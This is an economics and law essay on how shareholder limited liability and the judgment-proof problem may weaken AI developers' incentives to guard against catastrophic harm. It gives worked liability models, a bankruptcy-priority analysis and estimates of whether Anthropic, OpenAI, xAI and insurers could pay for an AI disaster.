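# Shareholder limited liability and investors' tolerance for catastrophic AI risk

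## Limited liability and unpaid injury claims

Limited liability is the rule that a shareholder can lose the money invested in a company but does not owe the company's debts. Suppose a company with no loans and no insurance owns assets worth $100 million, and an accident at its plant does $500 million of harm to people living nearby. A court orders the company to pay the full amount, so it hands over everything it has and closes. Its owners lose $100 million because their shares are worthless. The injured bear the other $400 million, except for whatever their own insurers, charities or taxpayers cover.

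A share is a unit of ownership in a company that entitles its holder to a fraction of whatever the company pays out to its owners. The neighbours in the example have a tort claim, which is a legal claim for compensation for wrongful harm, usually between parties who have no contract with each other. The unpaid $400 million is the shortfall, the part of a damages award that the company's assets and insurance do not cover. Lawyers call a party judgment-proof when its assets and insurance are too small to pay the damages it may owe. Whether a company is judgment-proof therefore depends on the size of the harm. The company in the example could easily pay a $5 million claim, but it was judgment-proof against a $500 million accident long before the accident happened.

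Limited liability protects shareholders as owners, but a shareholder who personally takes part in wrongdoing can still owe damages for it. The law also shields managers and lenders. Carney (1998) points out in *Limited Liability* that managers generally do not owe damages for what their subordinates do, and that lenders generally are not liable for their borrowers' obligations.

The explosion at the West Fertilizer Company in West, Texas, on 17 April 2013 roughly matched the example. Ammonium nitrate stored there detonated, killing 12 emergency responders and three members of the public, injuring more than 260 people and damaging more than 150 buildings beyond the site, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Recommendation Status Change Summary* (2021). The company held $1 million of liability insurance, and one of its lawyers told the Los Angeles Times that it had no further policy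 on top of that (*Texas plant that exploded had $1 million in liability insurance*, 2013). Business Insurance (2016) gives the Board's estimate of insurance-related losses as $230 million and reports that the company filed for bankruptcy. The liability policy covered less than half of one per cent of that amount. The estimate does not measure the shortfall exactly, because it is not a court award and some of the loss will have fallen on the insurers of the damaged buildings.

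In *Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts*, Hansmann and Kraakman (1991) dispute the common view that limited liability is fair because a large company's small shareholders have no say in how it runs its plants. Their example is a company with $2 billion in net assets that does $3 billion of damage. If lack of control excuses the shareholders from the last $1 billion, it should also excuse them from the first $2 billion, since that payment also comes out of the value of their shares. The company would then owe nothing, which hardly anyone believes. Hansmann and Kraakman concede that the fairness argument might hold if managers cared only about their company's growth, since such managers might fear bankruptcy but be indifferent to any further bill sent to shareholders. They think the weight of evidence is against this picture of listed companies. Their reply does not address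 the economic defence of limited liability, that it attracts money from people who cannot watch managers closely.

### Lenders and accident victims

A bank that lends to a company faces the same limit, because it normally cannot collect from the shareholders if the company fails. But the bank chose to lend, and beforehand it could read the accounts, ask for more interest, take a building as collateral, restrict payouts to the owners, or refuse the loan. It could also require the owners to guarantee the loan personally, which is common in small companies. Carney describes general agreement among scholars that lenders pass the cost of limited liability back to the company through such terms. A bank that sees a 2 per cent chance of losing the whole of a one-year loan needs about two extra percentage points of interest to break even, and the owners pay for their protection through that extra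 interest.

Unlike a company's contractual creditors, people living next to its plant cannot check its finances before the company injures them or demand a fee for the chance that it will be unable to pay, as Hansmann and Kraakman stress. The owners therefore decide alone how much of their property is available to pay for the harm they may cause. This is why Hansmann and Kraakman would keep limited liability for contract debts and abolish it only for torts.

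Some victims, such as customers and employees, fall between the two groups because they have contracts with the company but courts may still treat their injuries as torts. Hansmann and Kraakman propose asking whether these victims could have assessed the danger in advance and declined to deal with the company. By this test, a business that negotiates terms for using an AI model looks much like a lender, but a patient harmed when a criminal uses the same model to attack a hospital's computers clearly does not. A teenager who clicked through a chatbot's terms of service is harder to place, but seems closer to a victim who made no real bargain.

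Carney notes that a lender who presses a company to take fewer risks, to protect its own loan, may also make accidents less likely. The size of this effect must depend on what the lender stands to lose. A bank with collateral worth more than its loan can expect repayment even if the company injures thousands of people, as long as the accident does not destroy the collateral.

### Who gets paid in a bankruptcy

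In a US bankruptcy, the order of payment can leave victims with much less than one would expect from the company's assets. A lender with collateral has a secured claim, so it is paid first from that property, up to the property's value. If the loan exceeds that value, the lender is an ordinary unsecured creditor for the rest.

Section 507 of the U.S. Code's *Title 11—Bankruptcy* lists the unsecured claims that have priority after secured claims. They include the expenses of the bankruptcy itself, recent wages up to a cap, contributions to employee benefit plans and various taxes. Grain producers and fishermen rank sixth. Claims for death or personal injury are tenth and last on the list, and qualify only if someone unlawfully operated a motor vehicle or vessel while drunk or drugged. Railroads are an exception. Section 1171, reproduced in FindLaw's *11 U.S.C. § 1171*, treats injury and death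 claims in a railroad's reorganisation as administrative expenses, which rank near the top. Other accident victims share what is left with suppliers, unsecured bondholders and the remaining creditors, in proportion to what the company owes them, and shareholders rank behind them all.

If the company with $100 million of assets has borrowed $60 million against them and owes its suppliers $25 million, its owners have only $15 million to lose. After the accident, the secured lender takes its $60 million. If another $5 million goes to priority claims, $35 million remains for unsecured claims of $525 million, or one dollar for every fifteen owed. The victims receive about $33 million of their $500 million, and the suppliers get less than $2 million. These other claims have increased the victims' shortfall from $400 million to about $467 million, although the company owned as much property as before.

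Delay can also leave a claim unpaid. If a product causes an illness that appears only after many years, the owners may have closed the company and distributed its assets by then. According to Hansmann and Kraakman, state laws commonly let claimants pursue former shareholders for three to five years after a company dissolves, and then only for sums connected with the assets it distributed.

### How little a company may hold

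LoPucki (2026) observes in *Against Limited Liability* that no generally applicable US law requires a business to hold a minimum amount of capital or buy liability insurance to cover the accidents it might cause. Courts sometimes disregard the company and make its owners pay, which lawyers call piercing the veil, but thin capital alone is not a sufficient reason. LoPucki argues that limited liability for torts is a costly economic mistake, and would instead make the people who control a company pay.

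Companies in some trades must hold minimum assets or insurance. Federal law has required this of hazardous waste companies since 1976, and states set minimum insurance for taxis, often at a small fraction of what a serious crash costs. Texas had no such rule for fertilizer storage. PropertyCasualty360, in *West Fertilizer Co had 1m in liability insurance* (2013), reported that none of four state agencies with some oversight of such plants required them to carry general liability insurance.

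LoPucki's conclusion that tort liability is "optional" for a company's owners goes too far for a business that needs expensive equipment of its own, because victims can reach any equipment the company has not pledged to lenders. But owners can reduce what victims can reach by pledging assets to a friendly lender, moving property abroad, or placing a dangerous activity in a subsidiary, a company that another company owns. Because the parent company is only a shareholder in the subsidiary, it can collect the subsidiary's profits as dividends in good years and lose only what it left inside if there is a disaster.

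It is difficult to establish how often owners do this deliberately. Hansmann and Kraakman cite the economists Ringleb and Wiggins, who found that the number of small firms in hazardous industries grew unusually fast between 1967 and 1980. One would expect this pattern if owners were trying to escape injury claims, but it does not prove the motive in any particular case. The study also did not separate subsidiaries of large companies from independent firms.

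LoPucki cites an estimate by the law professor Michael Simkovic that business owners shifted $4.3 trillion in risk and loss to third parties in 2017, about a fifth of US economic output. LoPucki thinks the true figure is higher. The estimate is very broad and covers more than unpaid injury awards.

### Where the rule came from

American states adopted limited liability mainly to attract business, or to avoid losing it to their neighbours. New Hampshire did so in 1816. Massachusetts made shareholders liable for company debts in a general statute of 1808, then repealed that liability in 1830. Carney attributes the change across New England to demand for manufacturing charters and competition from other states. England followed in 1855, after a debate about speculation, fraud, credit and safe places for working people's savings, in which accident victims hardly figured. Hansmann and Kraakman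 suggest that legislators took a rule suited to lenders and applied it to everyone, at a time when injury claims large enough to bankrupt a listed company were "presumably" rare, though they offer no count. LoPucki likewise places the rise of tort liability in the 1960s and 1970s, long after the states had adopted limited liability. A later episode fits this account less well. When savings institutions collapsed in the United States, their lawyers and accountants faced catastrophic claims, and those professions rapidly adopted new forms of partnership with limited liability. Carney reads this as a sign that fear of such claims can itself drive the spread of the rule.

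### Investors in AI developers

Hansmann and Kraakman wrote in 1991 that new technology, better knowledge of hazards and new procedures for mass lawsuits had made it possible for injury claims to exceed the worth of even very large corporations. LoPucki now lists artificial intelligence, virus laboratories and cyber-warfare among the technologies that could cause still larger disasters. Mint reported in *AI startup with 12 million users faces bankruptcy* that Character Technologies, which owns the chatbot service Character.AI, filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. The company hopes to use the bankruptcy to resolve claims that include lawsuits alleging its chatbots encouraged children to harm themselves.

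The larger concern is with frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Venture funds, cloud computing companies and stock market investors supply much of their funding. If a model caused a disaster that its developer could not pay for, shareholders would ordinarily lose their stake and owe nothing more. This protection may not affect their decisions to invest. They might expect the company to be able to pay any damages, or not think about disasters at all. They might also be so afraid of losing a valuable stake that protection from further losses makes no difference to them.

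The first question is whether investors in AI developers give less weight to possible disasters because the law caps their losses, and whether this affects developers' safety decisions. The second is whether it would help to make investors, or those who control the companies, pay injury claims that the companies cannot, given that owners can hide assets or sell their shares to people without any, and that some of the worst accidents may be unforeseen.

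## How a cap on losses weakens the incentive to take care

A company with $500 million in assets loses the same amount whether it causes $500 million or $5 billion in damage, so liability for damages gives it no extra reason to prevent the larger accident. Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) turned this observation into a model that Hansmann and Kraakman and later writers have relied on.

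In the model, a company decides how much care to take before anyone knows whether there will be an accident. Let x be the cost of its care, p(x) the probability of an accident, and D the damage an accident would do. More care makes an accident less likely, but each further dollar achieves less than the one before. Society bears both the cost of care and the average damage, so the best level of care is the one that minimises

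x + p(x)D.

The company also pays for its care, but it cannot pay more in damages than its assets, A. It therefore minimises

x + p(x)·min(D, A),

where min(D, A) is the smaller of the two amounts. If its assets cover the damage, the two sums are identical and the company chooses the care that society wants. If they do not, it behaves as though an accident would do only A of damage.

To measure the difference, assume for convenience that p(x) = p0·e^(−kx), where p0 is the risk if the company takes no care and k is the speed at which care reduces it. Each extra dollar then removes the same fraction of the remaining risk. The company stops spending on care when another dollar would save it less than a dollar in expected damages, which happens when the risk has fallen to 1/(kA). The best level of spending for society would reduce the risk to 1/(kD). The accident is therefore D/A times as likely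 as it should be, and the company spends ln(D/A)/k too little on care, where ln is the natural logarithm.

Suppose an AI developer has assets of $500 billion and could cause a disaster costing $5 trillion. The risk is 10 per cent a year if it takes no care, and each additional $7 billion or so a year spent on care halves it (k is 0.1 per billion dollars). The efficient choice is to spend $39.1 billion a year, which cuts the risk to 0.2 per cent. The developer instead spends $16.1 billion, which leaves the risk at 2 per cent, ten times the efficient level. Compared with the efficient choice, this saves the developer about $14 billion a year in care and expected damages, but adds $81 billion a year to victims' expected uncompensated losses.

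The multiple of ten depends on the shape of the curve, not on the invented values of p0 and k. If halving the risk always meant doubling the budget, the same developer would leave the accident about 3.2 times as likely as it should be. Nobody knows which curve, if either, describes how spending on AI safety reduces risk. The multiple also doesn't measure how large the risk is. If the risk should be one in a million, a tenfold increase would make it one in 100,000.

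The calculation also assumes that the company takes some care. With assets below $100 billion, the developer in the example would spend nothing, because even its first dollar of care would save it less than a dollar. The risk would then stay at 10 per cent however much poorer the company became, and the D/A formula would no longer hold. Shavell proves more generally that companies with few enough assets take no care, and that above that point care rises with assets.

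Another assumption is that the company is risk neutral, meaning it cares only about average results and treats a 1 per cent chance of losing $100 as equal to a certain loss of $1. Hansmann and Kraakman think this is reasonable for a parent company that has many other businesses or whose shareholders have spread their money widely, but unrealistic for an individual owner. Shavell writes that a risk-averse owner with assets equal to the possible damage would presumably take more than the efficient level of care.

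The cap also weakens companies' incentive to close the gap by buying insurance. In Shavell's example, someone with $30,000 who buys full cover against a $100,000 claim spends 70% of the premium on losses that would otherwise fall on the victim. The developer above would spend 90% of its premium that way. A risk-neutral company in this position never buys cover voluntarily, even at a price equal to the average claim. A risk-averse company buys it only if its assets are large enough.

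### Limited liability as an option

The same incentive can be seen by working out what limited liability is worth to the owners. Let V be the value of the company before it pays damages of D. With limited liability, the owners end up with max(V − D, 0), the larger of V − D and zero. If they had to pay the company's debts themselves, they would end up with V − D even when that was negative. The difference between these two outcomes is the shortfall, so limited liability is worth the average shortfall to a risk-neutral owner. That average includes the years with no accident, when the shortfall is zero.

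Limited liability gives shareholders the equivalent of a put option, which is a right to sell something at a price fixed in advance, however little it is worth by then. After a disaster, they can hand the ruined company to its victims and owe nothing more. In the example, the shortfall after a disaster is $4.5 trillion, so at a risk of 2 per cent a year this protection is worth $90 billion a year. At the efficient level of care, it would be worth only $9 billion a year.

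Victims receive no payment for the protection that limited liability gives shareholders. Simkovic (2018), in *Limited Liability and the Known Unknown*, compares it to insurance without a premium, and argues that investors benefit most while a danger is new and poorly understood. People inside an industry usually learn of its dangers before regulators do. Many tobacco company scientists believed by the 1950s that smoking was harmful, yet the industry was still publicly denying in 1999 that this had been scientifically proven. During such a period, insiders can move their assets out of reach before anyone demands safety rules or compulsory insurance.

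An option also becomes more valuable as the range of possible results widens. Suppose a company worth $100 billion can choose between a safe project that earns $10 billion for certain and a risky one with a 90% chance of earning $30 billion and a 10% chance of causing $500 billion of damage. The safe project leaves the owners with $110 billion. The risky one leaves them with $130 billion or nothing, which averages $117 billion, so they prefer it. Once the victims' unpaid losses are included, its average result is only $77 billion.

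However, investors may be too frightened to take some risks that are worth taking. Simkovic accepts that limited liability may help overcome this fear and so encourage investment and growth. A cap on losses could move a nervous investor closer to the right decision, while pushing a risk-neutral one further from it. The value of the option is also a poor guide to owners' behaviour if they never think about the disaster.

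### Strict liability and negligence

The calculations so far assume strict liability, under which a company owes damages whenever it causes harm, however careful it was. Under a negligence rule, the company owes damages only if it took less care than the law requires. Shavell assumes that courts set this standard at the efficient level. A company that meets the standard owes no damages, whereas under strict liability more care only makes liability less likely.

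This gives some companies that could not pay in full a reason to take full care anyway, but not the developer with $500 billion. Meeting the standard would cost it $39.1 billion a year, while its cheapest option below the standard costs $26.1 billion: $16.1 billion for care and $10 billion in expected damages. It therefore breaks the rule and accepts the risk of being sued. With the exponential formula, a company meets the standard only if its assets are at least 37 per cent (one divided by e) of the possible damage, a threshold of about $1.84 trillion here.

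| Company's assets | Care under strict liability | Yearly risk | Care under negligence | Yearly risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 trillion | $39.1 billion | 0.2% | $39.1 billion | 0.2% |
| $2 trillion | $30.0 billion | 0.5% | $39.1 billion | 0.2% |
| $500 billion | $16.1 billion | 2% | $16.1 billion | 2% |
| $200 billion | $6.9 billion | 5% | $6.9 billion | 5% |
| $100 billion | nothing | 10% | nothing | 10% |

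A less demanding standard could sometimes prevent more accidents. If courts required only $25 billion of care, the developer with $500 billion would find it slightly cheaper to comply, and the risk would fall from 2 per cent to about 0.8 per cent. A court would need to know a great deal about the company's finances to choose such a standard deliberately.

Shavell treats care as effort with a money equivalent, so it does not reduce the assets available to victims. If care costs cash, a company that may go bankrupt is partly spending money that its victims would otherwise collect, which makes care cheaper for its owners. MacMinn's *On the Judgment Proof Problem* (2002) concludes that strict liability then produces more care than negligence, the reverse of Shavell's ranking. Treating care as a cash cost barely changes the worked example. The developer with $500 billion spends $16.0 billion instead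 of $16.1 billion, and one with $2 trillion still does slightly better by meeting the legal standard, so neither rule is safer in every case.

To prove negligence, victims must also show what a careful developer would have done, which is difficult when experts disagree about how to make a model safe. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, proposes that courts borrow product liability's "malfunction doctrine", which lets victims rely on how a product failed without identifying the exact defect. Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, accepts that strict liability might reduce risk where negligence is hard to prove. But Geistfeld warns that strict liability could leave the people it is meant to protect worse off if their cost of insuring against injury rises by more than the extra safety is worth.

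*Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (Tsalidis, 2026), a proposal from the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, calls for strict liability when the most powerful AI systems cause a catastrophe. It describes harms too large for any victim, insurer or business using the model to absorb. If such a harm is also too large for the developer to absorb, strict liability removes the need to prove carelessness but does not change the cap on shareholders' losses.

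### Entry, size, debt and payouts

A cap on losses also affects whether anyone starts a dangerous business. Shavell gives the example of an electricity company with $100 million of assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of doing billions of dollars of damage, because it considers only the $100 million it could lose. The AI developer above would stay in business if it earned more than $26.1 billion a year before paying for care and damages. But at the level of care it chooses, its care and the average damage cost society $116.1 billion a year. If it earned $50 billion a year, its owners would profit while the business made society about $66 billion a year poorer.

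Under a negligence rule, even a rich company pays nothing for the accidents that still happen when it meets the legal standard of care, so it may carry on a business whose harms exceed its benefits. Shavell notes that a lack of assets makes this tendency worse.

Limited liability can give owners a reason to keep each company small. Hansmann and Kraakman give the example of a small taxi firm with a fairly high chance of injuring someone, where the damages would not be far above what the firm is worth. If the owner buys another cab, people injured by the existing cabs can claim against that one too. The owner therefore has a reason not to expand, although the industry as a whole will have too many cabs, spread among too many firms.

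Companies with a low risk of a mass disaster may instead grow too large. Hansmann and Kraakman mention Bhopal in India, where a gas leak from a pesticide plant killed thousands of people in 1984. Suppose a company worth $1 billion has a 0.1 per cent chance each year of doing $100 billion of damage. An expansion adds $200 million to its value and raises the chance to 0.15 per cent. The owners' average annual loss rises from $1 million to only $1.8 million, but the average annual damage rises from $100 million to $150 million. Hansmann and Kraakman expect companies to grow too large mainly where growth raises the chance of an accident faster than it raises output. This might apply to frontier developers if more capable models became dangerous faster than they became productive, but nobody has established that they do.

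If owners can divide a business into subsidiaries at no cost, they no longer need to keep it small. Hansmann and Kraakman conclude that limited liability's only remaining effect on size is to make the business as a whole too large. They also report cases where the motive for restructuring was fairly clear. Philip Morris formed its holding company partly to shield each of its businesses from the others' liabilities, and after the Exxon Valdez oil spill, Shell announced plans to have independent contractors ship its crude oil.

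Borrowing further weakens the incentive to take care. Suppose $300 billion of the AI developer's $500 billion comes from a lender with good collateral, which leaves the owners only $200 billion to lose. They cut spending on care from $16.1 billion to $6.9 billion, and the risk rises from 2 per cent to 5 per cent. Hansmann and Kraakman argue that limited liability therefore encourages owners to use more debt. If accident victims were paid before lenders in bankruptcy, all lenders would charge for the danger, as those without enough collateral already do, and debt would lose this advantage.

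Paying out $300 billion in dividends would weaken the incentive just as much as borrowing it. Closing the company before slow-developing injuries appear puts even more assets out of victims' reach, but it works best when the owners can sell those assets piece by piece. According to Hansmann and Kraakman, many state courts hold a buyer who continues a company's product line liable for injuries the seller caused. Escaping liability by breaking up the company would therefore be expensive for owners whose business is worth much more as a whole than in parts.

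### What owners still have to lose

Limited liability weakens the incentive to take care without removing it. The developer in the example voluntarily spends $16.1 billion a year on precautions because its owners do not want to lose $500 billion. If its value doubled to $1 trillion, it would spend another $6.9 billion a year and halve the risk. A rising valuation should therefore make a developer more careful, as long as the damage it could cause does not rise as fast.

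Shavell uses a single number for what the owners can lose and what the victims can collect, but the two amounts may differ greatly. Much of a young technology company's value is profit that investors expect in the future, which may vanish after a disaster. If the developer's property would sell for only $100 billion, its owners would still lose $500 billion, but the victims would receive at most $100 billion. A high share price can therefore discourage recklessness without providing much money to compensate victims.

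Owners can also lose more than a court orders them to pay. If an accident doing $20 billion of harm drove away enough customers to cut the company's value by $200 billion, the owners would have a much stronger reason to prevent it than liability alone gives them. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that this kind of market pressure works best for small risks and for accidents involving a company's own products. It is less reliable for catastrophes that harm people outside the market, where the cap on liability also matters most. It also helps little when a company is already close to failure. In the model, if the developer's value fell to $50 billion, its owners would have too little left to lose to justify any spending on care.

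Trout lists being judgment-proof as one of several reasons firms take too little care. Others are that owners may expect a government rescue, competitors may be racing for customers, and founders may be too optimistic. Optimism can reduce spending on care as much as the cap does. A founder who expected to pay the full $5 trillion, but thought the disaster was only one-tenth as likely as it really was, would also spend $16.1 billion. Making that founder's investors liable for the shortfall would correct the mistake only if they understood the risk better and could persuade the founder to act on it.

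### AI products with extreme risks

Shavell's model has one kind of accident, but an AI product may cause frequent small harms as well as a rare disaster. The economists Chen and Hua model this combination in a 2026 article in The Economic Journal, circulated in 2024 as the working paper *Product Safety in the Age of AI*. The working paper's example is a self-driving vehicle. Errors by the AI or its human user can injure other people, and the AI could also cause harm so large that making the company pay in full is impractical.

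Chen and Hua find that charging the company more than the actual harm for ordinary accidents can discourage it from giving the product too much autonomy, and can leave society better off even if it reduces spending on research. If the research reduces the AI's risks generally, a well-designed liability rule can produce the efficient amount of both autonomy and research. If the research specifically targets the extreme risk, liability cannot achieve full efficiency, and regulation that limits the risk can do better. In an abstract for a 2024 seminar, Hua adds that the best levels of liability for AI and for human users differ even when the two cause identical losses.

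Charging a company extra for ordinary harm can make up for the disaster losses it couldn't pay, but may still give it too little incentive to fund research that reduces only the risk of disaster. Suppose a product does $100 million of ordinary harm a year, and its risk of a disaster adds another $50 million on average, of which the company could pay only $10 million on average. Charging the company $140 million for the ordinary harm brings its total expected bill to $150 million, equal to all the harm it does. Research that halves both risks then saves the company $75 million, which equals the harm the research prevents. But research that halves only the risk of disaster saves the company $5 million, although it prevents $25 million of harm. Work on stopping a model from helping someone build a biological weapon may be of this second kind, since it does little to prevent the model's everyday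 mistakes.

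## How much of an AI disaster a developer could pay for

If a developer and its insurers can raise $150 billion, they can pay for an accident that does $40 billion of damage without any money from shareholders. If the accident does $400 billion of damage, they fall $250 billion short. Under present law the victims bear that loss, even though the shareholders may well have enough money between them to cover it.

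A larger disaster could also exceed the owners' wealth. If shareholders were liable, a court could still collect from them, but perhaps only a few cents for each dollar of damage. If the disaster destroyed the courts or killed the people who might have sued, no one could collect anything. Zvi Mowshowitz similarly argues in the newsletter thezvi that Anthropic's shares and bonds would perform identically if AI killed everyone.

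Harms therefore fall into three ranges: those the company could pay for, those its owners could pay for but it could not, and those that no one could pay for or that would leave no court to order payment. Shareholder liability could make the difference between partial and full compensation only in the second range. In the third, it might still make owners more careful beforehand, but it would do little for victims afterwards.

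### Anthropic's cash and commitments

Anthropic is the easiest stand-alone developer to place on this scale because in October 2026 it published a prospectus, which describes a company's finances and risks before it sells shares to the public. Anthropic held $112.4 billion in cash and $19.3 billion in short-term investments on 30 June, according to a passage quoted in thezvi. Outside banking, only Google and Berkshire Hathaway held more, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (2026).

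In November, Anthropic sold shares to the public and, separately, to seven technology companies. It expected to receive about $104.8 billion after fees, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Takes Anthropic to Wall Street in Record $81 Billion IPO* (2026). It will use some of that to pay taxes on employees' share awards. The Irish Times' *Anthropic shares jump 17% after record Wall Street listing* (2026) puts the company's cash after the sale at about $230 billion.

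Anthropic has also promised to spend about $900.9 billion, nearly all of it on computing, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Stock Jumps 38% In Nasdaq Debut After Record $107.3B IPO*. Most of this is for computing it has yet to receive, so it is not ordinary debt. About $70.7 billion falls due in the 12 months from 30 September. Anthropic had third-quarter revenue of $16.96 billion and an operating loss of $567 million, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). It can therefore meet those bills as long as its customers stay.

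If Anthropic paid $150 billion in damages after an AI disaster, it would have about $80 billion left. A year's computing bills could use up most of that if revenue collapsed, so the largest award it could pay and survive may be well below $230 billion. A much larger award would bankrupt it unless it could borrow or sell more shares.

### Why victims could not collect the market value

Anthropic ended its first day of trading, 19 November, with a market value of about $1.3 trillion, or $1.8 trillion including shares it may still have to issue (The Paypers, *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO*, 2026). It might still be unable to pay for a trillion-dollar disaster. Market value is the price of all the shares, and the company has never held most of that money. A disaster could also wipe out the expected profits that support the share price.

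*Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* (Boston 25 News) reports that Anthropic's prospectus warns that a serious incident involving any frontier AI could damage the industry's reputation and bring sweeping regulation. An accident for which Anthropic itself owed damages would presumably hurt it more. Anthropic's valuation can also fall a long way without a disaster. In early October, prospective buyers thought the company might be worth as much as $2 trillion. In November, after a briefing on its finances and a fall in technology shares, they were discussing $1.2 trillion to $1.3 trillion, The Paypers reports.

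A company can turn some of its market value into cash by selling new shares, but only if buyers think the company is worth more than it owes. Suppose an accident cuts Anthropic's value to $400 billion, before subtracting $600 billion in damages. If someone invested another $100 billion, all of it would go to the victims and the company would still be $100 billion short. Investors would do better to wait and buy the business out of bankruptcy.

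That possibility also gives the victims some hope. A bankruptcy court can keep a business running and give its creditors shares in it, so the victims might receive part of its remaining market value as well as its cash. How much they received would depend on whether people still wanted to use its models. Trout observes that the smaller AI companies' assets are mostly intangible or consist of skilled staff, and that California does not enforce agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor. Researchers could therefore leave during a bankruptcy, reducing the value left for creditors, though the court could still sell the company's software.

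Anthropic's contracts with suppliers would reduce the victims' share further. It owes Google at least $114.5 billion for computing up to July 2033 and Amazon at least $110 billion up to April 2036, whether or not it uses the capacity, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). It also has about $161.2 billion of equipment leases with Broadcom, a chip company, and can leave them only after a default. From early 2027, however, it can cancel its agreement with SpaceXAI, worth up to $120.5 billion, on 90 days' notice. An earlier draft of the prospectus listed at least $518 billion of planned spending, about 80 per cent of which was impossible to cancel or payable regardless of use, according to CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*.

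If a bankrupt Anthropic abandoned these contracts, the suppliers could claim for their losses, normally alongside the victims as unsecured creditors. Their claims would be for less than the full contract price, because they would save the cost of providing the service and could rent the chips to someone else. The claims would be larger if the disaster had also reduced demand for AI, because the suppliers would find fewer customers. If Anthropic kept operating in bankruptcy, its bills for the computing it used during that time would generally be paid before the victims' claims, as an expense of the bankruptcy.

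Suppose the damages are $500 billion and Anthropic has $230 billion to divide. With no other creditors, the victims receive all $230 billion. If suppliers are also owed $100 billion, the victims receive about $192 billion, and if suppliers are owed $300 billion, the victims receive about $144 billion. Google and Amazon would rank behind the victims as shareholders but share the money with them as suppliers.

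### Start-ups and large groups

Trout, who works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, asked in 2025 whether frontier developers could pay an unexpected liability of $20 billion. Trout chose that sum because it is roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover, not as a forecast of what an AI disaster would cost. Alphabet (Google's parent company), Microsoft, Meta and Amazon each had net assets of hundreds of billions of dollars, so Trout thought the liability was extremely unlikely to bankrupt any of them. Smaller developers such as Mistral and Cohere would plausibly fail. OpenAI and Anthropic might be able to raise the money, unless the accident scared off their investors.

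Anthropic's ability to pay has grown very quickly. Trout put its valuation at about $60 billion and its annualised revenue at about $2 billion. Its cash alone is now more than eleven times the $20 billion. OpenAI's finances are less public because it has not listed its shares, but The Paypers reports that it is seeking a valuation of $1.25 trillion before new investment, which suggests that it could also raise $20 billion. Trout expected large swings in either direction and warned that the start-ups might end up either very judgment-proof or not judgment-proof at all.

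Trout concludes that being judgment-proof is not the main reason AI companies take too little care, and is surprised by this, having previously argued the opposite. In support, Trout offers a gut feeling that neither Sam Altman of OpenAI nor Elon Musk of xAI would act much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash.

However, Shavell's model also predicts a small change. OpenAI was worth about $300 billion at the time. With the care curve used for the $500 billion developer in the previous section, putting another $20 billion at stake would raise its spending on care by only about $0.6 billion a year. Whether the cap on losses matters depends on how Altman and Musk would behave if their companies' owners had to pay whatever the companies could not after a $5 trillion disaster. Trout's $20 billion test does not cover disasters of that size, for which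 even the richest developers may be judgment-proof.

A large group has an advantage over a stand-alone developer because its other businesses can keep earning. People would probably still search with Google and look at advertisements on Instagram after an accident with one of Google's or Meta's AI models. But victims can reach those earnings only if they have a claim against the company that receives them, and they might not have one if a separate subsidiary developed the model. Google is itself a subsidiary of Alphabet, but it is extremely rich in its own right.

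The same uncertainty affects xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. HeadTopics' *Anthropic Raises $81 Billion in Record IPO, Closes First Day at $97.17* gives SpaceX's market value as about $1.95 trillion. If SpaceX itself develops or sells the models, victims could claim against SpaceX, which also owns the rockets. If a separate subsidiary does so, SpaceX could let it fail, though it might choose to rescue it to protect its own reputation.

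Trout studied xAI while it was still independent and thought it much better able to pay damages than its small revenue implied. The company had a supercomputer with perhaps $4 billion of chips, if xAI owned them, and Musk, whose fortune was then about $374 billion, backed it. Victims could ordinarily have collected from the value of the chips, but not from Musk's fortune.

### How much insurers could add

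The largest property and liability policies, such as those for airlines and nuclear plants, cover losses in the low billions of dollars, according to Trout. A company might reach $20 billion by combining several, which is less than a tenth of Anthropic's cash. American property and casualty insurers together had a surplus (capital beyond what they expected to pay out) of about $1.1 trillion, but they also need it for every hurricane, fire and car crash. According to a LawAI blog post, unpredictable losses are particularly expensive for insurers because they must hold more capital in reserve.

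Developers seem to have bought far less than $20 billion of cover. In October 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had about $300 million of insurance for emerging AI risks, though its sources disagreed about the amount and $300 million was at the upper end (Semafor, *Insurers grapple with covering AI claims*, 2025). According to The Decoder's summary of the report, *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*, both companies were considering using investors' money to pay claims that insurers would not fully cover. Anthropic was already using some of its own funds for a $1.5 billion settlement with authors. The claims were mostly about copyright, so they are better evidence of insurers' willingness to cover AI lawsuits in general than of their willingness to cover disasters.

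Investors' money already belongs to the company, so setting it aside in a fund does not increase what the company has. The fund could still help victims if suppliers and lenders could not claim it. OpenAI had discussed creating a captive, an insurance company owned by the business it insures, according to a repost of what appears to be the original article, *Insurers balk at paying out huge settlements for claims against AI firms*. OpenAI told the reporters it did not have one.

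Anthropic warns in its prospectus that a catastrophic AI incident might be too large for any single insurer and "potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", as quoted in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. The company also says it may be unable to buy some AI cover at a reasonable price, or at all, which could leave it with large uninsured losses, according to The National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*. The finance professor Jay Ritter told CBS News that companies routinely list many dangers in a prospectus, so the warning is not a sign that Anthropic expects such an incident. But Trout's figures suggest that Anthropic is right about the limits of insurance.

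Even a large general policy might not cover an AI disaster. Trout thinks existing policies almost certainly exclude warlike acts, nuclear harm and failures of critical infrastructure. Insurers are also adding exclusions specifically for AI. Hunton's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* reports that by the middle of 2026 they had filed 2,369 exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies across 49 states. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) cites a press report that state regulators had approved more than 80 per cent of insurers' requests to exclude AI damage from corporate policies.

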